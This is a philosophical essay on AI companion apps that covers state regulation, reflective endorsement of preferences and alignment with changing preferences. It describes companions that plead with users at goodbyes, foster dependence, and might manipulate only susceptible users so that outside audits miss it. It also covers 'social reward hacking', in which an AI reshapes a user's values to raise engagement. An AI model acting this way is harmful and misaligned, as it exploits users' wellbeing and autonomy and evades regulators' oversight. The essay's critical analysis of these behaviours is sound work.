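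Most American state laws on AI companions combine several tests. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. All but New York's earlier companion law and Rhode Island's add duties towards minors, generally including reasonable measures against emotional manipulation, dependence and rewards for longer use. Connecticut also forbids a company to offer minors a companion if it could reasonably foresee that the companion was capable of certain harmful interactions.

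### Which rules a regulator can check

A regulator can check for a banned feature from outside by repeating the audit of farewells. It opens test accounts, says goodbye 200 times and counts the pleas. If a companion pleads in 1.5% of its replies, 200 goodbyes will produce no pleas about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so Flourish's perfect score doesn't rule out a low rate of manipulation.

A more serious problem is that a companion might plead only with people who seem susceptible, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Auditors who test it only as a cheerful, generic user would never see the pleading. They would need test users who sound lonely, have talked to the companion for weeks and have given in to its pleas before.

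A duty about dependence is much harder to enforce from outside. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and invites them to come back whenever they feel misunderstood. No single message looks harmful, but after months the child may rely on the companion at the expense of other people. A regulator with test accounts can see the messages but not the reliance, and it also has to decide when ordinary attachment has become dependence.

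A company can find out how a feature affects its users by giving it to a random half of them and comparing how the two groups fare, as it already does to improve retention. A regulator could require such tests and have an independent auditor check them. California took a step in this direction in September 2026, when it required chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to independent audits, Levy reports. Testing harmful features on children would be unethical, though, so companies would have to test removing those features or rely on evidence from adults.

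The two approaches cover each other's gaps. A list of banned features is easier to enforce than a duty about dependence, but also easier to get round. The duty covers tactics nobody has thought of yet, but it leaves companies and regulators arguing about what it means. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly cover how companies train their models, which may be the source of much of the behaviour.

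A narrower rule, requiring the companion to let users go when they say goodbye, would address Ben's problem most directly. It would cover cliffhangers as well as pleas, and it wouldn't require anyone to define dependence. A regulator could test compliance with a few hundred conversations. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, because someone who is thinking of suicide may also say goodbye.

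### What lonely people could lose

Any of these rules might take something useful away from people who have little else. De Freitas cites the Common Sense Media survey in which 12% of American teenagers had used companions for emotional or mental health support. If a fifteen-year-old has no friends at school and can't talk to her parents, a ban on companions doesn't give her anyone else to talk to.

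Wertheimer saw a similar problem with exploitative deals that benefit both sides. Even if the deal is wrong, forbidding it can hurt the person the ban is meant to protect. The ship's master was better off paying £1,000 than going without a rope. The court could help him by lowering the price only because the tug had already done its work. A rule made in advance must still leave companies willing to offer the service.

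Ben is 20 points better off with the pleading companion than with none, so he would lose those 20 points if a rule banned the companion. If the rule banned only the pleas, he would be 40 points better off than he is now. The company would lose whatever the extra minutes bring in, but if Ben pays a flat subscription, those minutes mostly add to its computing bill, so it would have little reason to withdraw the service.

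Many rules fall between these extremes. New York's limit on memory makes it harder for a companion to build a false sense of intimacy, but a boy who described being bullied on Monday also has to explain it again on Tuesday. The EU proposal would restrict memory too, but unlike New York's list, it has an exception for safety, so a chatbot could take account of suicidal thoughts a child had mentioned the night before.

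Broad definitions can affect tools that aren't meant as companions. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the bill covered tutoring, language-learning and accessibility tools. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports the council's claim that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential technology. That is an exaggeration if companies can remove only the banned features. The final law exempts some tools that can't discuss anything outside a narrow purpose, but it still covers general chatbots. A company might find it cheaper to exclude children than to make sure its chatbot never flatters them.

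The strictest of these rules protect children, so they would do little for Ben. Once a New York company has checked his age, S9051B allows its companion to tell him every night that it can't live without him. Lawmakers generally let adults decide what they will put up with, and Ben says he would choose his companion again.

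## Reflective endorsement and its hard cases

After six months, Ben says he would choose his companion again. His answer seems better evidence of what he wants than his logs or ratings, because he has had time to think and knows how things have gone. So perhaps a preference counts as satisfied only if the person would stand by it on reflection.

A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Heathwood discusses in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), shows the appeal of this proposal. Someone gets you addicted to a drug and supplies it free for life. You wake each day with a strong desire for an injection, which is neither pleasant nor painful, and you always get it. You now satisfy one more strong desire every day, but your life is no better. An app could do something similar by sending a notification that makes you want to open it, then a few messages that remove the urge.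 Parfit's solution was to count "global" desires, which are about part or all of one's life. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* explains that on this theory addiction is bad for people because they don't want an addicted life.

The argument for endorsement has four premises:

1. What a person approves of on reflection has more authority than whichever of her desires is strongest.
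2. Careful reflection gives her a stable answer.
3. She knows the relevant facts when she reflects.
4. The informed self who gives the answer has the same interests as the actual self who lives with it.
5. So a companion satisfies her preference if she would endorse it on reflection, and doesn't if she wouldn't.

### Does reflection have authority?

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of how people endorse some of their desires over others. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or not have a particular desire a second-order desire. For example, to understand his patients, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug without wanting to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move her to act.

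Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates it, fights it and always loses. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt argues that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't have resisted the craving, while the unwilling addict takes it against his will.

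Ben resembles both men. Twenty minutes into a conversation, he wants both to stay and to leave, and he would rather act on the desire to leave. He is like the unwilling addict for the next forty minutes, when he stays anyway, though his urge is probably not irresistible. When someone asks him about the companion as a whole, he is like the willing addict. He isn't contradicting himself, because he can approve of having the companion and disapprove of staying so long. His overall approval after six months doesn't extend to every part of the experience.

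His approval wouldn't clear the company of responsibility either. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that if someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both may be fully responsible for his taking the drug.

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson objects that a second-order desire is still only a desire. Adding it to a conflict doesn't explain why it should take priority over the other desires. Someone might not care which of her second-order desires prevails, and moving up to third-order desires raises the same problem. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress. He held that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question arises. Watson replies that refusing to go any higher is arbitrary.

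The objection is good, and Frankfurt's own text supports it, since he allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously. If Ben wanted to leave after twenty minutes only because he had read in a horoscope that he should go to bed early, it would be odd to give this wish authority over his enjoyment.

Watson instead distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racket without thinking that doing so would be good in any way. A person's values are the aims and principles he would put forward, when calm and not deceiving himself, as part of a good and defensible life. Watson also thinks people mostly ask what is worth doing, and don't start by inspecting their desires. Ben probably doesn't ask himself which of his desires should prevail. He thinks he ought to ring a friend before it gets too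 late.

This gives the first premise better support, because reflection now involves weighing reasons. But Frankfurt and Watson are explaining when people act freely, not what benefits them. A man might think carefully and conclude that he doesn't deserve friends, and he would still be lonely even though the conclusion was his own.

### Is the answer stable?

A desire can change a person's judgement for as long as it lasts. Watson describes people who sincerely think something is worth having while they want it, but not before or afterwards. Ben may judge at half past ten that the conversation with his AI companion is worth more than a call to a friend, and regret the choice at breakfast. Asking him at a calm moment helps, but he could still give different answers on two calm mornings.

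Richard Brandt proposed a more demanding procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant information, presented as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Brandt counts a desire that survives as rational. Repetition is needed because people can know a fact for years without it affecting what they want, as many smokers do.

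David Velleman objected in 1988 that no single way of representing the facts is ideally vivid, and that different representations can affect people's desires differently. Ben's extra time comes to forty minutes a night, about the length of a television episode, or about 240 hours a year, which is ten days. We could show him the figure on a chart, or a photograph of a birthday dinner he missed. All of these are accurate, but he might endorse the companion after seeing one and reject it after seeing another.

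Brandt could require Ben to consider every representation, but the order and emphasis would still matter. The second premise is therefore true of only some preferences. If Ben gives the same answer under every fair presentation of the facts, we have good reason to rely on it. If his answer changes with the presentation, he may have no settled view to discover, like Joe choosing between cake and fruit in the cafeteria.

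### Which facts does the person need?

Getting what we want can disappoint us because we misunderstood it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. People can also fail to want what would please them, like someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it. Full-information accounts deal with both problems by making a person's good depend on what she would want if fully informed.

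Ben's answer depends on what he thinks the alternatives are. He is better off with his companion than with none, but he would be better off still with one that let him go when he said goodnight. If he has only used a companion that pleads with him to stay, "I'd choose it again" probably means that he prefers it to nothing. He could say so sincerely, and remember the past six months very well, without knowing the most important fact, which is that a companion that didn't plead would be better for him.

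Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, raises a more radical objection, that the whole approach is unworkable because some facts are available only through experience. Suppose Ben needs to compare a life with a companion to a life full of close friendships, and can know what each is like only by living it. If he lives them one after the other, the first will affect his experience of the second. After years with a companion that never loses patience, a friend's bad mood might bother him more than it otherwise would. If he forgets the first life before starting the second, he can judge each separately, but his judgements may conflict, and it isn't clear which should count.

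Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the idea of a fully informed adviser may be incoherent. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates the problem with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness. The adviser would have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life from the inside. An adviser who could appreciate both might no longer have a stable personality on which to base a preference.

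These objections are strongest against accounts that require complete information. The writer Gwern, who sets out Sobel's argument in the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*, replies that the argument works only if the informed self must never make a mistake. Norlin similarly suggests that Rosati might accept an account that requires people to know only as much as they can. Ben could then reach a verdict without living every possible life. A month without the companion, a month with one that doesn't plead, and a record of whom he saw would give him most of the information he needs, though his verdict could still be wrong.

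### Would an informed self want the same things?

Learning can change a person so much that her new desires are a poor guide to what would have suited her before. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), Shemmer imagines a labourer with little education whose informed self has studied mathematics and come to love proving difficult theorems. The informed self wants to spend the evening on a proof, but that desire has little to do with what would make the labourer's evening go well.

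Peter Railton tried to avoid this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. The mathematician shouldn't recommend theorems to the labourer, because he knows the labourer wouldn't enjoy them.

Shemmer asks what standard the adviser should use. Being well informed doesn't make someone kind. A man may want his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, but that doesn't make sweeping good for the neighbour, and an adviser might likewise want his former self to do things that aren't good for that self. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the account was supposed to explain. Shemmer considers four interpretations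 of Railton's view and finds only one that is coherent and determinate, and that one doesn't match what we ordinarily mean by wellbeing.

Rosati's other objection is that a person may not care what her informed self wants. Suppose a blunt woman's remarks hurt her friends. Her informed self needs empathy to understand how, but if the woman has none, advice that rests on empathy may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her loves it. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to a related argument of Rosati's by counting a person's ideals among her motives. On that view, the blunt woman might have reason to listen if she already wished to be kinder, even though she still lacks empathy.

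The third and fourth premises are therefore in tension. As an adviser gains experience, she can compare the options better but may become less like the person who needs the advice. An adviser who has enjoyed twenty years of dinner parties may find an AI companion dull and recommend human company to someone who panics in a crowded room. For most decisions about companions, a modest amount of information is the better compromise. For example, reading your diary from the last six months will probably teach you something without changing who you are.

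### A user who knows that the companion feels nothing

Dora, another invented user, thinks her companion feels nothing, and she doesn't mind. She likes its jokes and its help sorting out her day. She has read how it works and how the company makes money, and she endorses using it. She may still be missing something that her endorsement can't replace.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), seems to suggest that she is. The machine could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Once inside, you would believe it was all really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life. He thought we want to do things and not just experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that people haven't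 made.

Philosophers disagree about how far people's reluctance to plug in supports Nozick. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reported asking students to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, about half chose to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore be reluctance to change. But if people cared only about the quality of their experience, so many wouldn't have chosen to leave.

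Unlike someone in the machine, Dora has no false belief about what she is talking to, and she uses it for an hour a night, not for her whole life. The jokes are real jokes, and if the conversation helps her decide to change jobs, she really has decided. No one at the other end cares about her, but she wants amusement and help with her thoughts, and her endorsement is good evidence that she is getting both.

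However, some people, like the teenagers on Reddit, feel guilt or grief over a companion they know to be artificial. If Dora stays up late to avoid hurting her companion's feelings, her calm statement that it has none doesn't describe her motive. But if her behaviour fits what she says, Nozick's machine gives us no reason to call her preference exploited, though it gives those who share his view a reason to hope that she also has friends.

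### A user with nothing better on offer

Elias has moved to a remote village to look after his mother. He can't leave her in the evenings, and his old friends have stopped calling. He talks to an AI companion for two hours a night and, after careful thought, endorses the habit. He says he has come to prefer the companion to people.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines preferences of this kind. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when people's desires adjust to what is available without their noticing or controlling it. He contrasts this with deliberately learning to want what one can have. If Elias had told himself that he would be alone for some years and had better learn to enjoy it, his contentment would be his own achievement. But if he stopped valuing friends because missing them hurt, his preference is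 closer to the fox's.

Martha Nussbaum points out in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that adjusting to reality is often sensible. Children who want to fly like birds get over it, and we don't think they have been cheated. She therefore considers what people have learned to do without, as well as how their preferences formed. Some of the women she discusses had come to accept violence at home or lower pay than men for the same work. Nussbaum judges such situations against a list of central capabilities, the things a person should be able to do and be. The list includes forming attachments to other people, so by this standard Elias lacks something important even if he no longer wants it.

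A list like Nussbaum's can make outsiders too confident that deprived people don't know their own minds. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader holds that a preference calls for concern when it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and we have reason to believe the person would change it under better conditions and after scrutinising it. Khader also stresses that people with bad options often make reasonable bargains. Someone who accepts one loss to avoid a worse one hasn't necessarily come to think she deserves either.

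Elias might be making that kind of bargain. If he said, "I'd rather have friends, but this helps," his judgement would be clear, and he would be endorsing the companion as better than silence. But he says he prefers it to people, and he formed that view when people weren't available. The best way to find out whether this preference is adaptive would be to pay someone to sit with his mother on Thursdays and see whether he still stays in after a few months. If he does, we should take his preference more seriously. If he starts going to the pub and enjoys it, his earlier endorsement was sincere and informed about the companion, but it didn't show that his need for company had been met.

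None of this justifies taking the companion away. Elias may well be right that it is the best part of his evening, and removing it wouldn't bring his friends back.

### A user who is ashamed

Farah is a paramedic who talks to a companion for 15 minutes after a bad shift. She enjoys it, sleeps better and sees her friends as much as ever. But her colleagues joke about people who talk to chatbots, and she agrees that talking to one is pathetic. When she reflects, she wishes she didn't want to do it.

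Her desires have the same structure as those of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. If satisfaction required endorsement, the companion wouldn't satisfy her preference. That is hard to believe, since she wants to unwind and it helps her do so.

One defence of endorsement is that Farah hasn't really reflected. Watson describes people whose upbringing makes them feel guilty about divorce even though they see no good reason to stay married. They may call divorce wicked, but he denies that such a feeling amounts to valuing marriage. Farah could ask herself whether she would still disapprove if all her colleagues used companions too. If she wouldn't, her disapproval probably reflects their opinion more than her own.

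This helps in many cases, but suppose it would not disappear. After calmly considering the evidence, she thinks that a dignified adult should rely on people or cope alone. That is now one of her values in Watson's sense. We can say she is mistaken about what is good for her only by using another standard, such as her sleep, her enjoyment or her friendships.

Heathwood offers such a standard while still basing wellbeing on desire. He distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that only genuine attraction matters for wellbeing. That attraction doesn't have to be second-order or survive full information. Farah is genuinely attracted to her quarter of an hour, so it benefits her. A person who reopened an app with no attraction to anything in it would gain nothing by satisfying the urge, and neither would Parfit's addict. This standard handles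 Farah's case better than endorsement does. But if Ben enjoys his last forty minutes, it would also count much of what he enjoys in them as good for him, and we would still have to weigh that against what he gives up.

Shame is sometimes warranted. If Farah hid the companion from her husband because she was using it to avoid a conversation about their marriage, her discomfort might be the first sign that something was wrong. Stigma can also harm her if her colleagues would treat her worse for using the companion. That is a reason to be discreet or to want better colleagues, but it doesn't show that the companion fails to help her.

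### Endorsement against paternalism

The defence of relying on Ben's own endorsement, even in these cases, is that everyone else is worse placed to decide. A company has money at stake, a regulator has never met Ben, and psychologists disagree about what companions do. Ben also has to live with the result. Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that the standards for judging a person's life should not be completely alien to that person's own ends.

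Ronald Dworkin went further and argued that nothing can make a person's life better unless she endorses it. If a government forced an atheist to pray every morning, it is hard to see how the prayers would improve his life, even if prayer were valuable. Some goods, such as friendship, clearly work this way, since a friendship that one person regards as a chore isn't much of a friendship.

But judging that someone is mistaken doesn't give us the right to overrule him. We can tell Elias that he may be missing more than he thinks, offer him a free evening and leave the decision to him. In Ben's case we don't have to disagree with his values. If the companion let him go when he said goodnight, it would be following a decision he had already made, and he could still stay whenever he changed his mind.

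The main rival view is that some things are good for people whether or not they endorse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes hedonist theories, on which only pleasure matters in the end, from desire theories and objective list theories. An objective list might include knowledge, achievement and being cared for by someone.

Imagine two brothers who each receive an affectionate message every night, one from a sister who loves him and the other from a program that feels nothing. The messages are identical, and both brothers know who or what sends them. Neither cares whether anyone cares about him, and neither will ever need help. The first brother is better off on the objective list theory because somebody loves him, but not on Dworkin's view, because that love means nothing to him.

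Rosati gave five arguments that something can be good in itself for a person only if she is capable of caring about it, a milder requirement than Dworkin's. Sarch (2010) concludes that none of the five succeeds. If he is right, the first brother's indifference doesn't prove that being loved has no value for him. But the failure of those arguments doesn't show that it does have value for him, and people's intuitions about the brothers differ. The question is less pressing in real life, because people do need help sooner or later.

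If the rival view is right that being cared for is good for everyone, Dora's companion leaves her without one good thing. It can still give her comfort, jokes and a clearer head, and a product doesn't exploit a person merely by failing to supply everything that makes a life go well.

### Endorsement as evidence

David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires determine what is good for us should prefer informed desires to actual ones. We replace the batteries in a watch because there is a correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. Improving a person's desires in the same way seems to assume that there is already a fact about what is good for her. Sobel replies that information helps her preference respond to the thing she is judging. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we let her clean her palate between tastings, so that she responds to the ice cream and not to the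 toothpaste. We can do this without believing that one flavour is best for her whatever she thinks.

Sobel's reply works well for matters of taste, and Dora treats her companion as one. Elias and Farah fit Enoch's comparison better, because each can reflect honestly and still be wrong about whether a need has been met. Their endorsement, like the reading on a watch, is usually informative, but how informative depends on what might have distorted it.

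Suppose half of all users get what their preference is for, and we ask every user whether they endorse their companion.

| Situation | Endorse, if they get it | Endorse, if they don't | Chance that an endorser gets it | Chance that a non-endorser gets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No special pressure | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Nothing better on offer | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Strong stigma | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

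When a user is under no special pressure, her endorsement is strong evidence that the companion is giving her what she wants, raising the probability from 50% to 80%. Isolation makes endorsement much less informative, because isolated people approve of whatever they have, but a refusal to endorse is as informative as before. Stigma instead makes condemnation less informative, because a user may condemn her companion out of shame, but an ashamed user's endorsement is as credible as anyone's.

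Endorsement is neither sufficient nor necessary, since Elias may endorse a companion that leaves his need for company unmet, and Farah benefits from one she condemns. A woman with advanced dementia might be calmer after talking to a companion but no longer able to reflect on whether she approves of it. Her carers would have to judge the companion by whether she ate, slept and seemed less afraid.

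## Endorsement by a person the companion has changed

Isolation and stigma can distort what a user says about a companion, and so can the companion itself, by changing the user. Suppose Ben, when he signed up, thought a good evening was one spent with friends, even if they argued or turned up late. Six months later he finds his friends tiring, and thinks a good evening is one where somebody understands him without effort. He approves of his companion, and he is calm, informed and sincere. But if the companion gave him the standard he now judges it by, his approval is weaker evidence than it looks, just as exam results are weak evidence of good teaching if the teacher has rewritten the marking scheme.

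We could ask Ben whether he approves of his new standard, but the companion may have shaped that answer too. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, makes this point against theories like Frankfurt's. Desires at any level of a person's hierarchy, however high, may come from indoctrination or manipulation.

Ben's change of heart is invented, and no study has shown that companions make people value their friends less. But in the month-long trial of warm and cold models, the warm ones left people more inclined to seek AI companionship, which is some reason to take the possibility seriously.

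### Friends change people too

Every close relationship changes the people in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how love does this gradually. A coffee or dinner with a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, but after some decades together both people may have different tastes, plans and ways of seeing the world. Philosophers who study autonomy mostly accept that this is normal. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) reports that some think relationships help people become and remain autonomous, while others think a person's social position is part of what autonomy is.

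Changing a user is not in itself a fault in a companion. If we discounted every approval that a relationship had helped to form, we would have to discount what most happily married people say about their marriages. The more specific worry about companions is that some of the features a company keeps because they make users stay may work by changing what users value. A company can test those features on thousands of people, which a friend who talks someone into birdwatching hasn't done.

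### Socioaffective alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals or values. Researchers usually treat those goals as stable and formed outside the conversation. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that this assumption fails in a long relationship with an AI, because the relationship can change both what people want and the feedback they give. Ben may come to want different things, and he may also rate the same reply more generously because he has grown fond of the companion. Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI with its user's goals while accounting for how the user and the AI influence each other.

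The main danger they describe is "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more to clean up. In the social version, an AI uses social cues to shape what a user wants or perceives, which raises a short-term score, such as conversation length, while harming the user's long-term wellbeing.

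Kirk and colleagues set out three dilemmas for anyone designing such a system, and connect them to the psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness:

- *Present against later wellbeing.* A companion can give people what they want now or challenge them for the sake of a later benefit. If it writes Ben's awkward message to a friend, it saves him trouble tonight. If it makes him write the message himself, he may find the next one easier.
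- *Autonomy.* People need to make choices that are their own, but the relationship keeps shaping what they want. They also take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so a companion's influence may grow with attachment.
- *Human bonds.* A companion can relieve loneliness, but company without friction might leave people less able to compromise or handle conflict with other people.

They don't claim to resolve these dilemmas, and they accept that legitimate changes in preference are hard to tell from undue influence. One suggestion is that systems should help users notice patterns in the relationship that they "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them". For Ben, the same difficulty remains, because he might have rejected a pattern in his first month that he endorses in his sixth.

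### Which Ben should the companion serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores the result. They then let the reward function change too. At step t the world is in state s and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's action a influences both:

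(sₜ, θₜ), aₜ → (sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which we can use to score any event, even one that happens while the person is in a different state. We can therefore score Ben's sixth month by the values he had in his first, or the other way round. If no policy (a rule for choosing actions) scores highest under every reward function, someone has to decide which functions should count.

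Training methods make this decision even if the developers never think about it.

| Training method | Whose judgement it favours |
| --- | --- |
| Maximising engagement over a long period | The person's at each moment, as it changes |
| Asking for a rating when a conversation is over | The person's at the end |
| Learning someone's preferences once, then training on long simulated conversations | The person's at the start |
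| Maximising the rating of the next reply only | The person's now, ignoring what comes later |

Carroll and colleagues stress that these matches are approximate. For example, the usual method of training on human ratings can fit the second row or the fourth, depending on whether we count each fragment of text or each whole reply as a step.

All of these choices can go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, Bob scores exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at +10. A single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up the scores he gives at each step, exposing him twice totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead converts him. Favouring the person's starting values avoids this but can entrench bad ones. In another example, Charlie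 approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought when he begins using a therapy chatbot. The chatbot keeps encouraging them, although he might have come to question them later.

### Reliance, light use or nothing

Suppose a month of relying on the companion scores −2 by Ben's starting values and +3 by his later ones. A month of light use scores +1 by both, and a month without the companion scores 0.

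| Judge | Reliance | Light use | No use | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben's starting values | −2 | +1 | 0 | Light use |
| Ben's later values | +3 | +1 | 0 | Reliance |
| The average of the two | +0.5 | +1 | 0 | Light use |

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed weighting a person's different selves roughly as the last row does. But the weights don't have to be equal. If Ben's later values count for more than 60%, the weighted score for reliance rises above 1, making it the higher-scoring option. The scores don't show which weights are right.

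We could instead score each month by the values Ben holds in that month. Suppose reliance takes two months to change his values and light use doesn't change them. Over three months, reliance scores −2 − 2 + 3 = −1, and light use scores 3. Over six months, reliance scores 2 × (−2) + 4 × 3 = 8, and light use scores 6. An AI that plans further ahead therefore has more reason to make Ben reliant.

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, which doesn't require anyone to pick a judge. A policy π passes only if

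EU(π, θ) ≥ EU(inaction, θ) for every reachable θ

where EU is the total reward that the policy can be expected to bring by the reward function for θ. Among the policies that pass, the test then discards any that another one matches by every reward function and beats by at least one. Reliance fails because it scores −2 by Ben's starting values. Light use passes and beats no use by both sets of values, so the test recommends light use.

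But the test has to include every set of values that Ben could acquire under any policy, even one the company never adopts. Suppose a more intense companion could make him so devoted that he would rather have no companion than a rationed one. Light use scores −1 by those values, so it fails the test, and no use is the only option left. Ben may never hold those values, yet they rule out a policy that suits him now and would suit him later. The more ways a person could change, the more likely this becomes. If each of 20 possible sets of values had an independent 5% chance of ranking light use below no use, there would be only a 36% chance that none of them ruled out light use (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

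Doing nothing always passes the test, since it can't be worse than itself. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise the test partly for this and expect it to recommend inaction in many real cases. They are probably right about the result, but the cause is disagreement between a person's possible selves. The test prefers any better policy that passes, so it recommends inaction only when those selves don't all favour an alternative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but staying stuck is the worst outcome by every set of values, so the AI may encourage either one. A companion that helps a frightened person get through the night might pass in the same way.

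A rule based only on the scores also has to treat some cases alike that many people would judge differently. Suppose a shy man's companion keeps urging him to join a choir. A month of choir practice scores −2 by his starting values, because he dreads it, and +3 by his later values, because he loves it. Ben's reliance has the same scores, yet many people would trust the shy man's later judgement and Ben's earlier one. Carroll and colleagues make the point with an AI personal trainer. Its user, Diana, doesn't want nudges when she is tired but is glad of them once she has exercised, and her scores are identical to Bob's.

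Two simpler rules also fail to distinguish the choir from Ben's reliance. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgement afterwards. This rule allows both cases. Pettigrew's rule requires people to agree before the nudge as well as after it, which excludes both cases.

### Judging from the end

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so designers should limit that influence and not try to eliminate it. They call one of their limits reflective endorsement, although it concerns only how the person judges events afterwards. At the end of a period, T, the person's dissatisfaction with what has happened must not exceed a threshold:

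D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end. Dissatisfaction is high if, at the end, the person would rather have had some readily available alternative.

We can measure Ben's dissatisfaction as the monthly score of his best option minus the monthly score of what he got, both scored by his final values. We set the threshold at 1.

| What Ben gets | His final values | Dissatisfaction | Within the limit? |
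| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light use | Starting | 1 − 1 = 0 | Yes |
| Reliance | Starting | 1 − (−2) = 3 | No |
| Reliance | Later | 3 − 3 = 0 | Yes |
| Light use | Later | 3 − 1 = 2 | No |

Reliance breaks the limit if it leaves Ben's values unchanged, but not if it changes them. A company whose users regretted their evenings could therefore comply by making the companion less absorbing or by changing the users until they stopped regretting those evenings. The last row is worse, because once the company has changed Ben's values, the limit forbids light use and pushes the company towards reliance.

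Kanwal and Tran therefore add other constraints. Bounded influence does the most to stop a system from changing the person who judges it. It compares a person's expected preferences with those they would have had under a baseline, such as having no companion, and limits both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. Suppose the importance Ben gives to seeing friends would have stayed at 70 out of 100 without the companion, but falls by 5 points a month with it. The gaps in the first five months are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. If the limit on the total is 60, the companion breaks it in the fifth month, when the sum reaches 75, however content Ben is by then.

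The same limit would stop the shy man's companion if singing came to matter to him just as fast. Where the limit falls depends largely on the baseline used to measure change. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline in education, and they accept that "no intervention" is a poor baseline for someone whose preferences already reflect an addiction. We might allow a companion to change someone as much as a new friend would in the same number of hours.

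Their remaining constraints cover other routes by which a companion could win approval:

- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. It counts against a companion that keeps Ben talking when he thinks he should be ringing a friend. But the conflict also ends if he stops caring about the friend, so this constraint has the same weakness as approval at the end.
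- *Epistemic integrity* requires that the system not increase factual errors that affect what a person wants. It would apply if the companion led Ben to believe, falsely, that his friends had never liked him. It wouldn't apply if the companion changed his tastes without misleading him.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* tells the system to keep a person's options open when it isn't sure what they want. Ben can cancel a subscription in a minute, but he may not be able to revive a friendship after turning down six invitations.

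Kanwal and Tran's sketch leaves open how to measure these quantities and where to set the limits. Bounded influence protects Ben only if someone sets the limit before the companion changes him. If the company asks him afterwards how much influence he would have allowed, he may say that what he got was fine.

### How the desire arose

The shy man and Ben differ in how their values changed, so another approach is to examine the history of a desire. The philosopher John Christman proposed a test of this kind in 1991, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. Under this test, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if he didn't resist its development when he paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if he had paid attention. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free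 of self-deception. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, considers this attention to history a crucial advance on the theories Christman started from, including Frankfurt's.

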